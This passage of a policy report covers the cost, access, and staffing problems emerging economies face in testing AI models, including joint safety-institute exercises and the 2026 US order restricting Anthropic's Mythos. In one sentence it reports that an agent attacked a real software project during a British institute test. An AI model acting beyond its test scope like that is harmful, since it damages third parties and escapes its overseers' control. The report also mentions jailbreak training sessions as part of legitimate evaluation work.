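The most often quoted figure comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which compared 30 models in 42 scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news. Testing cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU-hours for open ones. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the combined cost at roughly $100,000. Dias uses HELM to show how expensive assurance can be for developing countries, but HELM surveyed the whole field, and a regulator usually needs to know about only one or two models.

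Question-and-answer tests have become cheaper since then. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical version, estimated that running nine models through 35 benchmarks would cost at most $11,739, or about $1,300 a model. For some models, the AI judges cost at least as much as the answers. At the low end, *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) made 16,564 calls to eight mostly small models for $5.35.

AI agents have pushed the cost of evaluating AI up again, because an agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task and the evaluator pays for every step.

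| Evaluation | What it covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *The Paradox of Robustness* | 8 models, 16,564 short calls | $5.35 |
| MedHELM | 9 models, 35 medical benchmarks | Up to $11,739 |
| HELM | 30 models, 42 scenarios | About $100,000 |
| PaperBench | 1 agent trying to reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models, 9 agent benchmarks, 21,730 runs | About $40,000 |
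| The same leaderboard with eight runs of everything | 9 models, 9 agent benchmarks | About $320,000 |

On average, one run on the agent leaderboard cost $1.84, the same as 5,700 of the short calls. The last row matters because agents are erratic. Hugging Face cites an agent whose success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. A bank whose agent pays bills needs to know the second rate, which costs eight times as much to measure.

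Evaluators have also found shortcuts for question-and-answer tests. These could have cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best known method gives only a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. But the central bank asked how often one model fails in Marathi, and the laboratory still needs hundreds of Marathi prompts to measure that.

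Spending more on a test does not always produce a better result. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to test completed 40%, while one that cost $171 completed 42%.

### Three levels of testing

| Level | What the laboratory needs | Can a middle-income country do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to a model over the internet | Laptops, model fees, a programmer, annotators | Yes |
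| Open-weight models on machines the laboratory controls | The same, plus rented or owned GPUs and an engineer to run them | Yes, usually with rented GPUs |
| Long agent tasks and tests of dangerous abilities | Isolated computers, secure rooms, constant monitoring, specialists in fields such as biology and cyber security | Only in part, and preferably with a partner |

A new laboratory should begin at the first level. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The main weakness is that the company can change the model before anyone repeats the test.

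The second level solves that problem for open-weight models, because the laboratory keeps its own copy. Dias reports that renting GPUs from Google costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month, which many universities and charities cannot afford. But a laboratory that tests one model at a time does not need to rent GPUs for a whole month. The GISTBench evaluation would take less than a day on eight H100s. Running the model properly is the greater difficulty, since a small configuration mistake can make a good model score badly. Staff should first check that they can roughly reproduce the developer's published scores.

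A national laboratory could also afford some agent tests. The agent leaderboard includes a set of airline customer-service tasks that costs between 31 cents and $180 per agent, and a laboratory could build something similar for banks with imaginary customers and money. Staff would still have to read the logs, because pass rates can mislead. In the original version of the airline test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

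The most demanding tests are hard to run safely, even for a well-funded laboratory. During a test in July 2026 at the British institute, one of the best funded in the world, an agent attacked a real software project. To find out whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, a laboratory needs biologists who can judge the answers and a way to keep those answers from leaking. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year. It also finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. An emerging economy could save a lot by waiting a year to repeat a British test, but by then criminals could afford the same ability too. For these dangers, it would do better to get the results early from a partner and spend its own money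 on protecting local systems.

### What Singapore and Kenya have done

A government can also organise tests without doing them itself. Singapore did this in its assurance pilot, which paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms from February 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each product had to be in use or about to be, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation. The firms had to test the whole application, and checking the organisation's procedures did not count.

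Twelve of the 17 products were for organisations' own staff. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for offensive content in products open to the public. They usually had to create test data for each product, and AI Verify Foundation concluded that nobody has the right dataset ready. Participants also found that checking only the final answer may not be enough, and that checking the intermediate steps helps to locate a fault. In the loan example, the tester would check the income the model read as well as the bank's decision.

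The pilot led to a more permanent "sandbox", opened by Singapore in July 2025, that connects companies with specialist testers, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*. India or Brazil could copy this quickly, since both have universities and software firms that could do the testing. But a company that suspects its product is faulty can stay out of a voluntary scheme. A central bank could prevent this among lenders by choosing which ones take part.

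For the international network's 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and marked test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself, but they add that this does not show whether it could have.

The cost of the runs was probably not the obstacle. At the agent leaderboard's average price, running both agents on all 156 Kiswahili tasks would have cost less than $600. Kenya had already done the part that takes the most human work and that foreign laboratories are least able to do. To repeat the exercise alone, it would need dependable access to the models and one or two engineers who could keep the software running.

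## Who controls access to models and shared tests

A laboratory can have good engineers and a thousand well-written Kiswahili prompts and still be unable to run a test because somebody else owns the model. This problem mostly doesn't arise with open-weight models or local banks' systems. But to test a closed model, a state without frontier developers depends on the company that owns it. It also depends on that company's government, as has been visible since June 2026.

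Shared tests can create a similar dependence. A country may join an international exercise, spend months on it and then have no way to repeat it. Adan and colleagues developed a framework for judging when participation gives evaluators real control, and applied it to twelve African projects and to the joint testing exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes.

### Two kinds of authority

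The framework has four dimensions, and each asks a different question:

- Power: who decides what to test, and who controls the resources the test needs?
- Access: on what terms can evaluators use those resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: is the test rigorous, and does it fit the setting where people will rely on the results?
- Independence: can evaluators choose their targets, publish their findings and carry on without anyone else's approval?

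Power over a test has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and how to analyse the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, funding and model access the test needs. In the sample test for India's central bank, the laboratory and the bank had full design authority because they wrote the prompts and set the failure threshold. But the laboratory reached the model through a company account, and the company could have ended the test by closing that account.

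Adan and colleagues also distinguish framework authority, the power to set a test's rules (such as what counts as harm), from content authority, the power to contribute tasks or languages under someone else's rules. They place each evaluator in one of four configurations, depending on who holds design and infrastructure authority.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | African projects |
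|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, wholly or mostly | Outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or the project has none | 5 |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly, but with too little to expand or continue | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | None; the EU's AI Office did this in one joint exercise |

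### What twelve African projects controlled

The researchers looked for evaluations that concerned African languages, institutions or users and took place between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three people coded each project separately and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

African participants had the least control in projects led from abroad. For example, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria collected fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients for a study led from Barcelona. The ten co-authors from African institutions are all credited with collecting images. Researchers in Spain did the rest of the work on one ordinary graphics card, so the need for expensive hardware does not explain why the African hospitals had no part in the analysis.

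Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, led the design of three benchmarks but ran them on short-term credits and grants. One, IrokoBench, drew on five sources of support, each with its own application. Another, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, and several members of its team worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but a team with such ties to its sponsor has a reason not to upset it.

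Adan and colleagues rate only two projects as highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A foundation grant paid for the work's roughly 20 hours of computing on powerful GPUs. South African universities used their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers to build SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets in five languages. Both teams kept their independence at little cost, largely because they worked with models they could run themselves and were not trying to examine a frontier company's closed model.

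Evaluators who need closed models have little assurance that they will keep their access. None of the access programmes that the African teams used renews automatically, and the companies do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. No project had documented access to a company's model before its release, so the findings came too late to affect the company's decision to release it.

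### Kenya's move from marking answers to writing tasks

The second part of the study covers the network's three published joint exercises, from November 2024 to July 2025. It has 29 records of what each institute did in each exercise, because the network has ten members and the United States was absent from the third exercise.

Kenya's role grew with each exercise. In the first, the American institute tested a model in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and the report mentions no African role in the analysis. In the second, Kenyan staff marked the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis. In the third, they also wrote the ten new fraud and phishing tasks and helped analyse the cybersecurity logs. Kenya and France were the only members to contribute new tasks to that exercise without leading part of it.

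Kenya took part in the shared tests but did not control how they were run. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, supplied the marking guides and led the analysis. Of the four institutes that helped design the third exercise without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running a model. Every institute that led an exercise also ran the models.

National income does not fully explain this pattern, because Canada's role was much the same. Canada translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analyses for both, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. Canada and Kenya may each have chosen this role as a sensible way to divide the work.

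But even a voluntary division of labour has drawbacks. The automated judges did worst in three languages, two of them Indian, although no Indian institute took part. The third was Kiswahili, where Kenya's staff could see the errors but Kenya had no control over the judges.

### How much the study proves

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on published documents. A report may describe the leading institute's work in more detail than anyone else's, so something marked "not documented" may still have happened. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, which leaves seven of the 29 records blank. The twelve African projects are those with enough public documentation to analyse, and may not be typical.

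The link between infrastructure and independence is a bigger problem. The paper finds that design authority alone never gave a team more than partial independence. It accepts that its definitions partly produce this link, since it counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, but its coding rule nearly guarantees the result. The paper rates a team as "partial" if the team controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw. Masakhane's three benchmarks fit that description exactly, so they could hardly have scored higher.

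The rule also counts a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own resource and a company's free credits as only partly its own. This is reasonable because a company can usually withdraw credits at will. However, a foundation can also decline to renew a grant, and Sunbird would look less independent under a stricter rule.

The evidence would be stronger if the case notes described teams that lost access halfway through their work or softened a finding to keep it, but they don't. The study establishes more narrowly that Kenya did a growing share of the intellectual work, and that no published document gives it the right or the means to do that work again.

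### Terms for a fair exercise

The paper turns its questions into conditions that anyone can check against an exercise's published record.

| Condition | Kenya in the July 2025 exercise |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Each participant gets model access and computing directly | Not met, on the published record |
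| The terms of access are written down and last several years | No published evidence |
| Tasks reflect participants' own risks, and somebody checks the automated judges in every language | Partly met: the tasks were relevant, but the judges were weak in Kiswahili |
| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build | Partly met: Kenyan staff are co-authors, but have no documented right to rerun the tests |

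The last condition would be the cheapest to meet. One of the two agents in that exercise used an open-weight model, and the Moonshot testing software is free. With the Kiswahili test set and written permission to use it, Kenya could probably repeat half the exercise without asking any company for access.

Direct access for everyone is harder to arrange. One institute running every test on one platform keeps the settings the same, whereas if ten institutes ran them separately, some of the apparent differences between languages would be differences between laboratories. Australia avoided this problem in the second exercise by running its own Mandarin tests alongside Singapore's. Kenya could do the same for Kiswahili, and any disagreement between the two sets of results would be informative.

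These conditions cover only relations between evaluators and those who supply their resources. Adan and colleagues leave legal protection out of the framework, although they cite research showing that people who probe companies' models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A government that wants universities to test closed models would also need to address those risks.

### Project Glasswing

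Access is tightest for models that can find flaws in other people's software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at this, and gave it only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. The aim was to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. According to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

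On 2 June Anthropic announced an expansion of access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. Unnamed sources told the Indian news agency PTI that these included a single-digit number of Indian organisations, some of them government agencies. Rediff does not list the other countries, so other emerging economies may also have gained access, but India is the only one whose case is documented in any detail.

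### The American order of June 2026

Ten days after the expansion, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every foreign national. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department worried that users could get past the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States had applied export controls to AI chips but never to a model, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out in an essay for the website Lawfare.

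Americans regained access first. By 27 June the US government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) says these were more than 100 American companies and institutions. General access returned at the start of July, almost three weeks after the order.

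For a foreign government, the most worrying feature of the order is that it restricted access by nationality. As worded, it would have excluded testers at the British institute as well as those in Nairobi. Running the model on local servers would not have avoided the restriction. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reports that Anthropic already serves Indian customers from rented data-centre capacity in India, but an Indian customer using those servers is still a foreign national. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights of such models usually stay in the United States and only access to them crosses the border.

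The order was also hard to foresee. Just Security, an American law and policy website, says the department has often restricted chip exports through unpublished letters to individual companies. A foreign ministry therefore cannot read the rule that cut off its access. Politics may have played a part too. According to another Lawfare article, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and some people saw the order as part of the government's wider quarrel with Anthropic. If they were right, countries around the world lost access to two models because of a dispute that did not involve them.

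Anyone testing Fable 5 in mid-June would have had to stop. A laboratory can limit the damage by saving every answer as it arrives, testing models from at least two companies and keeping an open-weight model on its own machines for comparison. It still could not finish testing the unavailable model.

The US government has since tightened its control over hardware as well. In November it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand because it feared buyers would re-export them, according to Webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). All of these except Singapore are emerging economies. Singapore helped lead all three of the network's joint exercises, so even a country with strong infrastructure authority depends partly on American consent to keep it.

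### What India obtained

India went to Washington to seek a promise of reliable access to American AI models. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," said S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the electronics and IT ministry, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). He argued that India could not build models such as Claude into its public digital systems without reliable access (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* that, according to Indian officials, the Americans had pledged to keep access open. But on 30 June Indian government sources still expected the United States to restrict new models before their wide release.

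On 3 July Krishnan said that India was negotiating with the Americans for access to Project Glasswing, although PTI's sources had said a month earlier that Indian government agencies were already in the programme. The published accounts do not explain the discrepancy, but those agencies may have lost access after the June order, or the talks may have concerned other parts of the government.

Without waiting for an answer, India's CERT-In set up a "war room" to look for flaws using the models it could get. How much this achieved is unclear, because reports give the same figure two meanings. In IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), Krishnan says that existing models could do 60–70% of the testing. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that the substitutes had 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. The first claim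 is more useful to a defender, but the 30–40% of testing that existing models can't do may cover the flaws that are hardest to find.

The talks succeeded. In early November, ministry sources said that CERT-In had access to Mythos and would begin using it slowly, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. They said that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". This was seven months after Anthropic announced the programme and four months after Krishnan described the negotiations.

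CERT-In gained permission to use Mythos to search Indian software for flaws, and it can decide which software to examine. An evaluator would also need permission to study how Mythos behaves, see new versions before release and publish what it learns about the model. Nothing published so far suggests that CERT-In can do any of these. These permissions matter less for protecting Indian systems, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that attention to frontier models can distract from basic security measures such as proper login controls.

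The June order also strengthened calls in India for self-reliance. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reports that the Indian government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal for a fund of $5 billion a year, about twenty times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget. Others wanted India to rely on open models instead.

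### What emerging economies can bargain with

Emerging economies' most obvious asset is their customers. India accounts for 16% of visitors to ChatGPT and Brazil for 5.8%, according to Dias, though many of those visitors presumably pay nothing. India's position is weaker with Anthropic, because it made up only 5.8% of the company's customers in 2025. In June Anthropic cut off every customer's access to its two best models to obey the American government, so the threat of losing its Indian customers would not have changed its decision.

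A government's ability to switch to other models may give it more bargaining power than the size of its market. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reports that during the shutdown, the start-up Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Lawfare noted that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gives Washington its own reason to keep access reliable. Foreign governments can use that argument in negotiations if they have a working alternative, since a ministry that has built everything around one American model cannot credibly threaten to switch.

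A government has more precise leverage when it buys AI systems. A health ministry's contract for a chatbot can include the right to test it, as well as access for several years and freedom to publish, which Adan and colleagues want for joint exercises. The contract should also specify which model will replace the first if it becomes unavailable. However, a contract cannot require an American company to violate a US export order.

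Data and language skills give a country limited bargaining power, because outsiders can often find another source. The network tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute taking part. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google used published literature to test medical models on herbal remedies from ten African countries, and no author worked at an African institution. Kenya's bargaining position is stronger while others are still asking for its help. It could agree to write the next set of fraud tasks on condition that it may keep and rerun them.

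Evaluators sometimes need data from the company. Dias notes that an American privacy law stops companies from giving foreign authorities users' private messages and stored files, even with names removed, unless the two governments have a suitable legal agreement. This could prevent a regulator from getting the data it needs to investigate how a chatbot treated the country's citizens, even if the company wanted to help. Diplomats would have to negotiate such an agreement, which would probably take a long time.

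The main argument against making demands is that they could provoke retaliation, like the tariff threats that followed the EU's rules. Dias expects dependence on foreign aid to make such pressure especially hard to resist, which is a reasonable prediction from Europe's experience. The November chip rules could give Washington another way to pressure Brazil, although their stated purpose is to prevent diversion.

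The risk probably depends on what a government asks for. A condition in its purchasing contracts affects only companies that want to sell to it, while a law covering all foreign models provokes all their developers at once. Acting with other countries also spreads the risk. Countries that need frontier access urgently may still decide to ask quietly, as India did.

### How a more hopeful argument has fared

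Three years earlier, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter far more to preventing a global AI catastrophe than most experts assumed. Adan is also the first author of the joint testing study. The earlier paper deals with influence in general, and access to models is only one part of that. Most of its four claims depend on how companies would continue to build AI.

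The first claim was that some of these countries might host supercomputers or data centres used to train very advanced models, and could then set rules for them. So far, most of the computing power has gone to the United States. The November licences support part of the claim, because the US government would not worry about chips in Malaysia or Brazil if their location made no difference. But they also show that a host country has limited power over its data centres when another country decides whether the chips arrive.

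The second claim concerned the people who rate models' answers during training, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A government could regulate this work if companies rely on workers in its country. Doing the work has not yet brought much say in testing. Kenyan staff also marked answers for the network's exercises, but this gave them no control over the model or the scoring.

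Abungu and colleagues' argument about open models has held up best. They expected that if companies kept releasing powerful models openly, developers in the Global South could retrain them into more dangerous ones, which would make local rules important. Open models are now good enough to replace Claude for some businesses. Emerging economies can test these models without permission, but they must also monitor what their own developers do with them, because an American order can't replace that oversight.

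Their last claim was that developing countries used diplomacy to change the rules on climate change and drug patents, partly by insisting that growth and public health came first. On AI, these countries have so far taken part in talks more than they have changed the rules. Kenya belongs to the international network and signed the September appeal for mandatory testing, but neither gives its testers the right to examine a closed model. India, which has neither joined the network nor signed the appeal, got access to Mythos through direct talks with Washington. Few other emerging economies are important enough to the United States to do the same.

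## Whether governments can train, hire and keep the staff

India's CERT-In was short of staff even before it got access to Mythos. Access to a model is of little use without people who can work with it. Those people have to learn the skills, accept a government salary and stay long enough to train their successors.

### Skills and a starting team

Technical tests require skills in machine learning, coding and statistics, according to Dias. Studying how a system affects people also requires fields such as sociology, anthropology and history. Both kinds of tester need to know the sector, and anyone who checks compliance needs to know the law. No one person has all these skills, and each organisation needs a different mix.

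| Body | Skills it needs most | A task its staff should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute or testing laboratory | Machine learning engineering, statistics, security, local languages | Reproduce a developer's published score, then explain why the Marathi result is lower |
| Sector regulator | Law, statistics, knowledge of the sector | Write a test requirement that a bank cannot meet with an easy test |
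| CERT | Security, log analysis, clear writing | Work out from an AI agent's logs whether it misused a permission |
| Standards or accreditation body | Drafting, auditing, some machine learning | Find the weak clause in a draft standard before the vote |
| Ministry | Policy, law, economics, social science | Put the right to test into a purchasing contract |

The team below illustrates how a small institute might start. It assumes $50,000 a year for an engineer (2,000 hours at the $25 an hour used in the laboratory's sample budget) and $30,000 for the other staff.

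| Post | People | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Technical head | 1 | $50,000 |
| Machine learning engineers | 3 | $150,000 |
| Statistician | 1 | $50,000 |
| Security specialist | 1 | $50,000 |
| Language leads, who write prompts and supervise annotators | 2 | $60,000 |
| Social scientist | 1 | $30,000 |
| Lawyer | 1 | $30,000 |
| Standards specialist | 1 | $30,000 |
| Manager for hiring, purchasing and contact with regulators | 1 | $30,000 |
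| Total | 12 | $480,000 |

These salaries would use up India's yearly allocation for AI safety, leaving nothing for annotators, model fees or rent. A poorer country could start with an engineer, a statistician, a language lead and a lawyer for $160,000, but one resignation could stop all testing.

Dias's interviewees said public research funders often undervalue ethics, social science and law. A ministry short of money might likewise cut the social scientist and the lawyer first. That would save only an eighth of the payroll, and the engineers would probably not know which local prejudices to test for or how to negotiate the right to publish.

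### Basic literacy for many officials

Governments need three levels of AI skills, though they tend to discuss them as one. A pensions clerk should know that a chatbot can invent an answer. A bank inspector should be able to specify a test and question the result. A tester has to build the test and find out why a model failed it. A few hours of training may be enough for the clerk, while the inspector needs weeks of practice and the tester probably needs years.

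India has pursued the first level on a large scale. Its online training platform for officials, iGOT Karmayogi, offers 176 courses on AI and other emerging technologies. Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages* reports 7.3 million enrolments and 5.4 million completions (74%). One course, YUVA AI for All, had 128,848 enrolments and a 64% completion rate.

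These figures count enrolments, so an official who takes five courses counts five times. They also measure only completion, and Tech Observer doesn't report what officials learned or did differently afterwards. Online courses are still a sensible way to reach so many people cheaply, at least where the internet works. In Indonesia, network dead spots keep some civil servants from digital learning, according to GovInsider's *With AI reaching Indonesia's civil servants, the bureaucracy needs to catch up*.

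Technology companies pay for some of this teaching. In 2023, the training company Apolitical launched the Government AI Campus with support from Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation. It aims to prepare one million public servants for AI (Apolitical, 2025). In Indonesia, more than 250 officials attended a 2024 programme on adopting and regulating AI. Google helped write the curriculum, according to ITU's *AI Policy & Skilling Lab*. A free lesson from Google on how a language model works is probably harmless, but a government should have someone other than Google teach its officials how to regulate the company.

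### Working skill for regulators

Courses for regulators are much smaller. Germany's aid programme FAIR Forward ran a course for Indonesian policymakers between November 2023 and March 2024, which Londa, Djohan and colleagues turned into a textbook, *AI Policymakers Training Handbook* (2024). BMZ Digital.Global's *The future is thinking along* describes a group of 23 policymakers who then joined a network of their peers in Africa and Asia. The network may prove more useful than the course, because officials who get stuck a year later can ask their peers for help.

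Several other programmes last only days:

- The International Telecommunication Union ran a free 33.5-hour course on AI standards for countries in South and Southeast Asia, with two webinars and four days in Kuala Lumpur, according to ITU (2025).
- Clingendael (2026), a Dutch institute, taught diplomats and officials from Southeast Asia online for four days in December 2025.
- AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, has a session for members of parliament in which they try to jailbreak a model themselves, as AI Safety Asia explains in its outline.

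AI Safety Asia says it has "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries since 2024, which could mean anything from a single event to months of study. An ITU course sets a clearer standard. Participants must score at least 70% on every online quiz before a workshop in Bangkok, where instructors also assess their work. Passing a quiz can show that an official understood the material that week, but not that she can challenge a bank's engineers.

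The Responsible AI Assessments, also from FAIR Forward, come closer to that because people learn by examining a real system. The programme worked with Eticas and local experts on seven pilot projects, in areas from farming to public services. BMZ Digital.Global's *Ethical crash test for AI* explains the method with an invented Ghanaian chatbot that answers questions about public services:

1. In a first call, the assessors ask the developers what the chatbot is for, who will use it and where its data come from.
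2. They then debate the likely risks with the developers, local language specialists, public service staff and people who might use the chatbot.
3. Their final report turns the recommendations into specific actions.

One of the real projects maps forests in Indonesia that store a lot of carbon. Josia Paska Darmawan, an Indonesian expert who took part, says the assessment helped the team respect local people's right to give or refuse informed consent. A test of the map's accuracy alone would not have covered consent.

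BMZ Digital.Global calls the assessments practical learning experiences but does not report how many faults they uncovered or whether participants could later run one on their own. It also says the method would need changes for generative AI and for health care. Anyone can reuse the guide, *Responsible AI Assessments* (2024), from GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency. A regulator could therefore have its own staff lead the next assessment while an experienced auditor watches.

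### Deep expertise for a few testers

India planned fellowships for 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. By July 2025, just over 200 students (1.5% of the target) had received one, according to Shine's *IndiaAI Data Labs Network*. The fellowships cover AI in general, so few of these students are likely to become safety testers.

India also plans 570 data laboratories, mostly in smaller cities, and about 30 had opened by September 2025. They teach responsible AI, data annotation and data preparation in Python. Testing laboratories need annotators in many languages, and these courses could train them. But Shine found no clear figures on how many students had completed the certified courses. India is also short of qualified instructors, according to Shine, and opening more laboratories won't help without more people to teach in them.

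AI Safety Asia offers a 12-week fellowship to junior researchers and government staff in Southeast Asia, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*, it teaches them to do policy research, manage risks and make governance decisions. The fellowship could give a good analyst a start in the field, but the testing team would still have to find its engineers elsewhere.

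Weak schooling limits the number of candidates for any of these programmes. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. Many leading AI degree courses are in the United States and Britain, and many are taught in English. Universities elsewhere often lack specialised teachers and powerful computers. Funding for AI safety cannot fix a country's schools, so for years each new institute will compete with companies for the same few graduates.

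### Pay and emigration

Okolo and Raji also cite a 2023 estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. That figure covers only elite researchers worldwide, so it does not show how many engineers leave Kenya or Brazil. Reliable comparisons of public and private AI salaries in individual middle-income countries are also hard to find. Governments could collect data on both by asking everyone who held a public scholarship where they work and what they earn five years later.

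Governments now also compete for engineers with companies in their own countries. Okolo and Raji list Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Bangkok, Jakarta and Lagos as emerging AI centres. Jobs in these cities encourage engineers to stay in the country but also give them more chances to leave government. An engineer who joins a company in Bangalore is still a smaller loss to India than one who moves to California, because she can teach an evening course or work for an Indian testing firm.

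Pralle and colleagues quote an industry report by the payroll company Rise, which found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had grown by 45% since 2023. A government that matched the market in 2023 and then raised salaries by 5% a year would pay about 20% less than the market in 2026. Rise's figures may not reflect salaries in Nairobi or Delhi, but an engineer who can work remotely for a foreign company may still compare her salary with them.

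A small team is very vulnerable to resignations. Suppose each of the three engineers in the illustrative institute has a one-in-three chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all three leave within two years, taking most of what they know about the tests with them, is then 17%. If the yearly chance of leaving were 15%, that risk would fall to about 2%. Paying the six technical staff 30% more would cost $90,000 a year, less than a fifth of the payroll, but whether it would reduce the yearly chance of leaving to 15% is a guess.

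### How legal form affects pay

Germany has the same problem, even though it has far more money. Its government wants world-class experts for its new AI safety institute, but a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a GmbH, a limited liability company, owned solely by the federal government.

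A company is not bound by public-sector pay agreements in the same way as a government agency, but it would still need parliament to pass a law exempting it from the *Besserstellungsverbot*. Germany has done this for SPRIND, a federally owned company that funds risky inventions. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay more when it has compelling reasons. The law also lets it carry 30% of its yearly federal money into later years, so it can wait for the right candidate without losing the budget for the post. Another federal company, DigitalService, introduced its own salary system in 2024. DigitalService's *About level, money, and fairness* describes the system as a balance between attractive pay, cost and fairness, among other aims.

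Britain's AI institute is part of a ministry, yet it pays more competitively than the rest of the civil service, so a government doesn't have to set up a company to offer better salaries. An emerging economy should therefore look for the quickest legal way to exempt a few technical posts from civil service pay rules. In some countries the central bank or a public university already sets its own salaries and could employ the testers.

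A separate company also has drawbacks. As sole owner, the German government would appoint the director and could issue instructions, so the legal form would not by itself protect staff who wanted to publish an embarrassing result. Higher pay for testers may also annoy the regulators they work with, especially if those regulators earn half as much and have to defend the findings in court. As of August 2026, the government had not chosen the institute's permanent legal form.

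Bitkom, which wants the same exemption, would first hire a technical head with an international reputation and let that person choose the founding team. It proposes at least €100 million for the first two years, released in stages as the institute recruits top staff. Few emerging economies could spend that much, but they could copy the order of hiring at no extra cost. Staged funding would keep a ministry from paying for a laboratory that has no staff, but it could also put off good candidates, who would have to leave secure jobs before the institute's full budget was guaranteed.

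### Other ways to find and keep people

**Secondments**, in which an agency lends its staff, are the fastest option. About two months after Germany decided to create its institute, a small group drawing on the country's cybersecurity office and network regulator was at work. But both agencies can enforce rules, so AI companies may hesitate to share secrets with the group. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might give regulators only general findings that don't identify a developer. That would reassure companies, but an emerging economy whose institute depends on regulators to act on its findings would lose much of the benefit of testing. Agencies also have to manage without the staff they lend, which would be hard for a CERT that already has vacancies.

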